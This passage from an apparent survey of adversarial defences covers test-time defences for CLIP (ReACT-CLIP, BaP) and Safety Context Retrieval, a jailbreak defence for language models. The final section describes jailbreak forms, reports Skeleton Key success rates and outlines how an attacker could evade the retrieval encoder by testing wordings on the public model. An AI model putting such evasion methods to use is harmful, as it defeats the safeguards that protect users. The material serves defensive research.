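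Several defences correct the image or its vector during classification, without retraining CLIP on adversarial examples. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, describe their method as the first of this kind for CLIP. They noticed that weak random noise changes the vector of an adversarial image unusually little, and called this "false stability". Their defence adds noise to each image. If the vector moves too little, the defence tries to undo the attack by altering the image by up to 4/255 to push the vector as far as possible from its current position.

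*ReACT-CLIP*, by Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), adjusts the correction to each image. It compares how far the image's vector moves under weak and strong noise. If strong noise moves it disproportionately far, or if small alterations to the image change the predicted probabilities, the defence averages the vectors of ten noisy copies and moves the original vector to the far side of that average. The amount of noise depends on the suspected strength of the attack. The averaging resembles RetrievalGuard's, but uses ten copies instead of 100,000 and provides no certificate.

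*Backdoor as Probe* proposes BaP, a defence that edits one layer of CLIP so that the internal changes typical of an attack produce a strong, easily measured signal. BaP adds a small counter-perturbation to images that trigger the signal before classifying them. Ordinary images skip this step and take 3.75 milliseconds each, compared with 57 for those BaP tries to correct.

The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD. The first two rows average over 12 datasets and the third over 16.

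| Defence and test | Pixel limit | What the attacker takes into account | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 1/255 | Nothing about the defence | 3.4% | 58.5% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 16/255 | Nothing about the defence | 0.02% | 59.8% |
| BaP | 1/255 | Neither detection nor repair | 1.0% | 52.3% |
| BaP, ImageNet only | 1/255 | Neither detection nor repair | 0.0% | 39.6% |
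| BaP, ImageNet only | 1/255 | Detection but not repair | 0.3% | 27.2% |

ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rises from 58.5% to 61.0% as the limit on pixel changes increases from 1/255 to 4/255, and then stays near 60% at higher limits. Real robustness cannot improve when the limit rises, because an attacker allowed to change pixels by 4/255 can also make any smaller change. Malik and colleagues attribute the rise to weak attacks being harder to detect. An attacker who knew this could use a small perturbation even when a large one was allowed, or design a larger one to avoid detection.

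Wang and colleagues tried an attack that avoids BaP's detector, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. The attack makes the edited CLIP misclassify the image while keeping the detector's warning signal low, but its loss does not account for how the repair step will change the image. An attack that accounted for this might succeed more often, so 27.2% probably overestimates BaP's robustness.

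These systems have not been tested in the same way as the web-image defence, and the perturbation sizes differ. But their results show that a defender can recover a great deal of accuracy without storing any images when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. On ImageNet and four of its variants, ReACT-CLIP averaged 45.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.5% under PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

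### Retrieved examples in a language model's prompt

Text systems can also search a database with a pretrained encoder. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses such a search to protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers it should refuse. A jailbreak can be a role-play, a translation or a long set of misleading instructions, and unlike an adversarial image, it need not be a small change to an original input.

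Safety Context Retrieval stores examples that pair a harmful request with a safe response. When a prompt arrives, the encoder finds the most similar stored requests. The method places these examples before the prompt, and the language model answers from the combined text. The Gemini version of the visual memory used image neighbours in much the same way.

With no k-NN vote, the language model has to determine whether the retrieved examples are relevant. A vote would reject even a harmless question about cooking, because every request in the database is harmful and has a safe response. Distance guarantees for nearest-neighbour votes do not apply, since a small change in the prompt may alter the model's answer even if the retrieved examples stay the same.

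The database begins with 50,000 ordinary harmful requests. When someone identifies a new type of jailbreak, the developer applies it to a few harmful requests and adds the results to the database, paired with safe responses. In preliminary tests on three models, adding four relevant examples to the prompt reduced the average success rate of new attacks to below 10%. One of these attacks, Skeleton Key, had succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defence and 40.6% of the time with a fixed set of examples that did not match it.

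The search usually found the right examples even when they were rare. For two of the three attack types, nearly every retrieved example matched the attack after 8 to 16 examples were added to the database. The search was less accurate for translated requests, partly because the database already contained other multilingual prompts.

The approach is quick to update and needs no retraining, but it depends on someone having already recognised the attack. An attacker could look for wording that the encoder places far from the stored jailbreaks but that still works on the language model. The same prompt would have to defeat both systems, but the attacker could test wordings on the encoder first if it is public. Chen and colleagues use gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which anyone can download.
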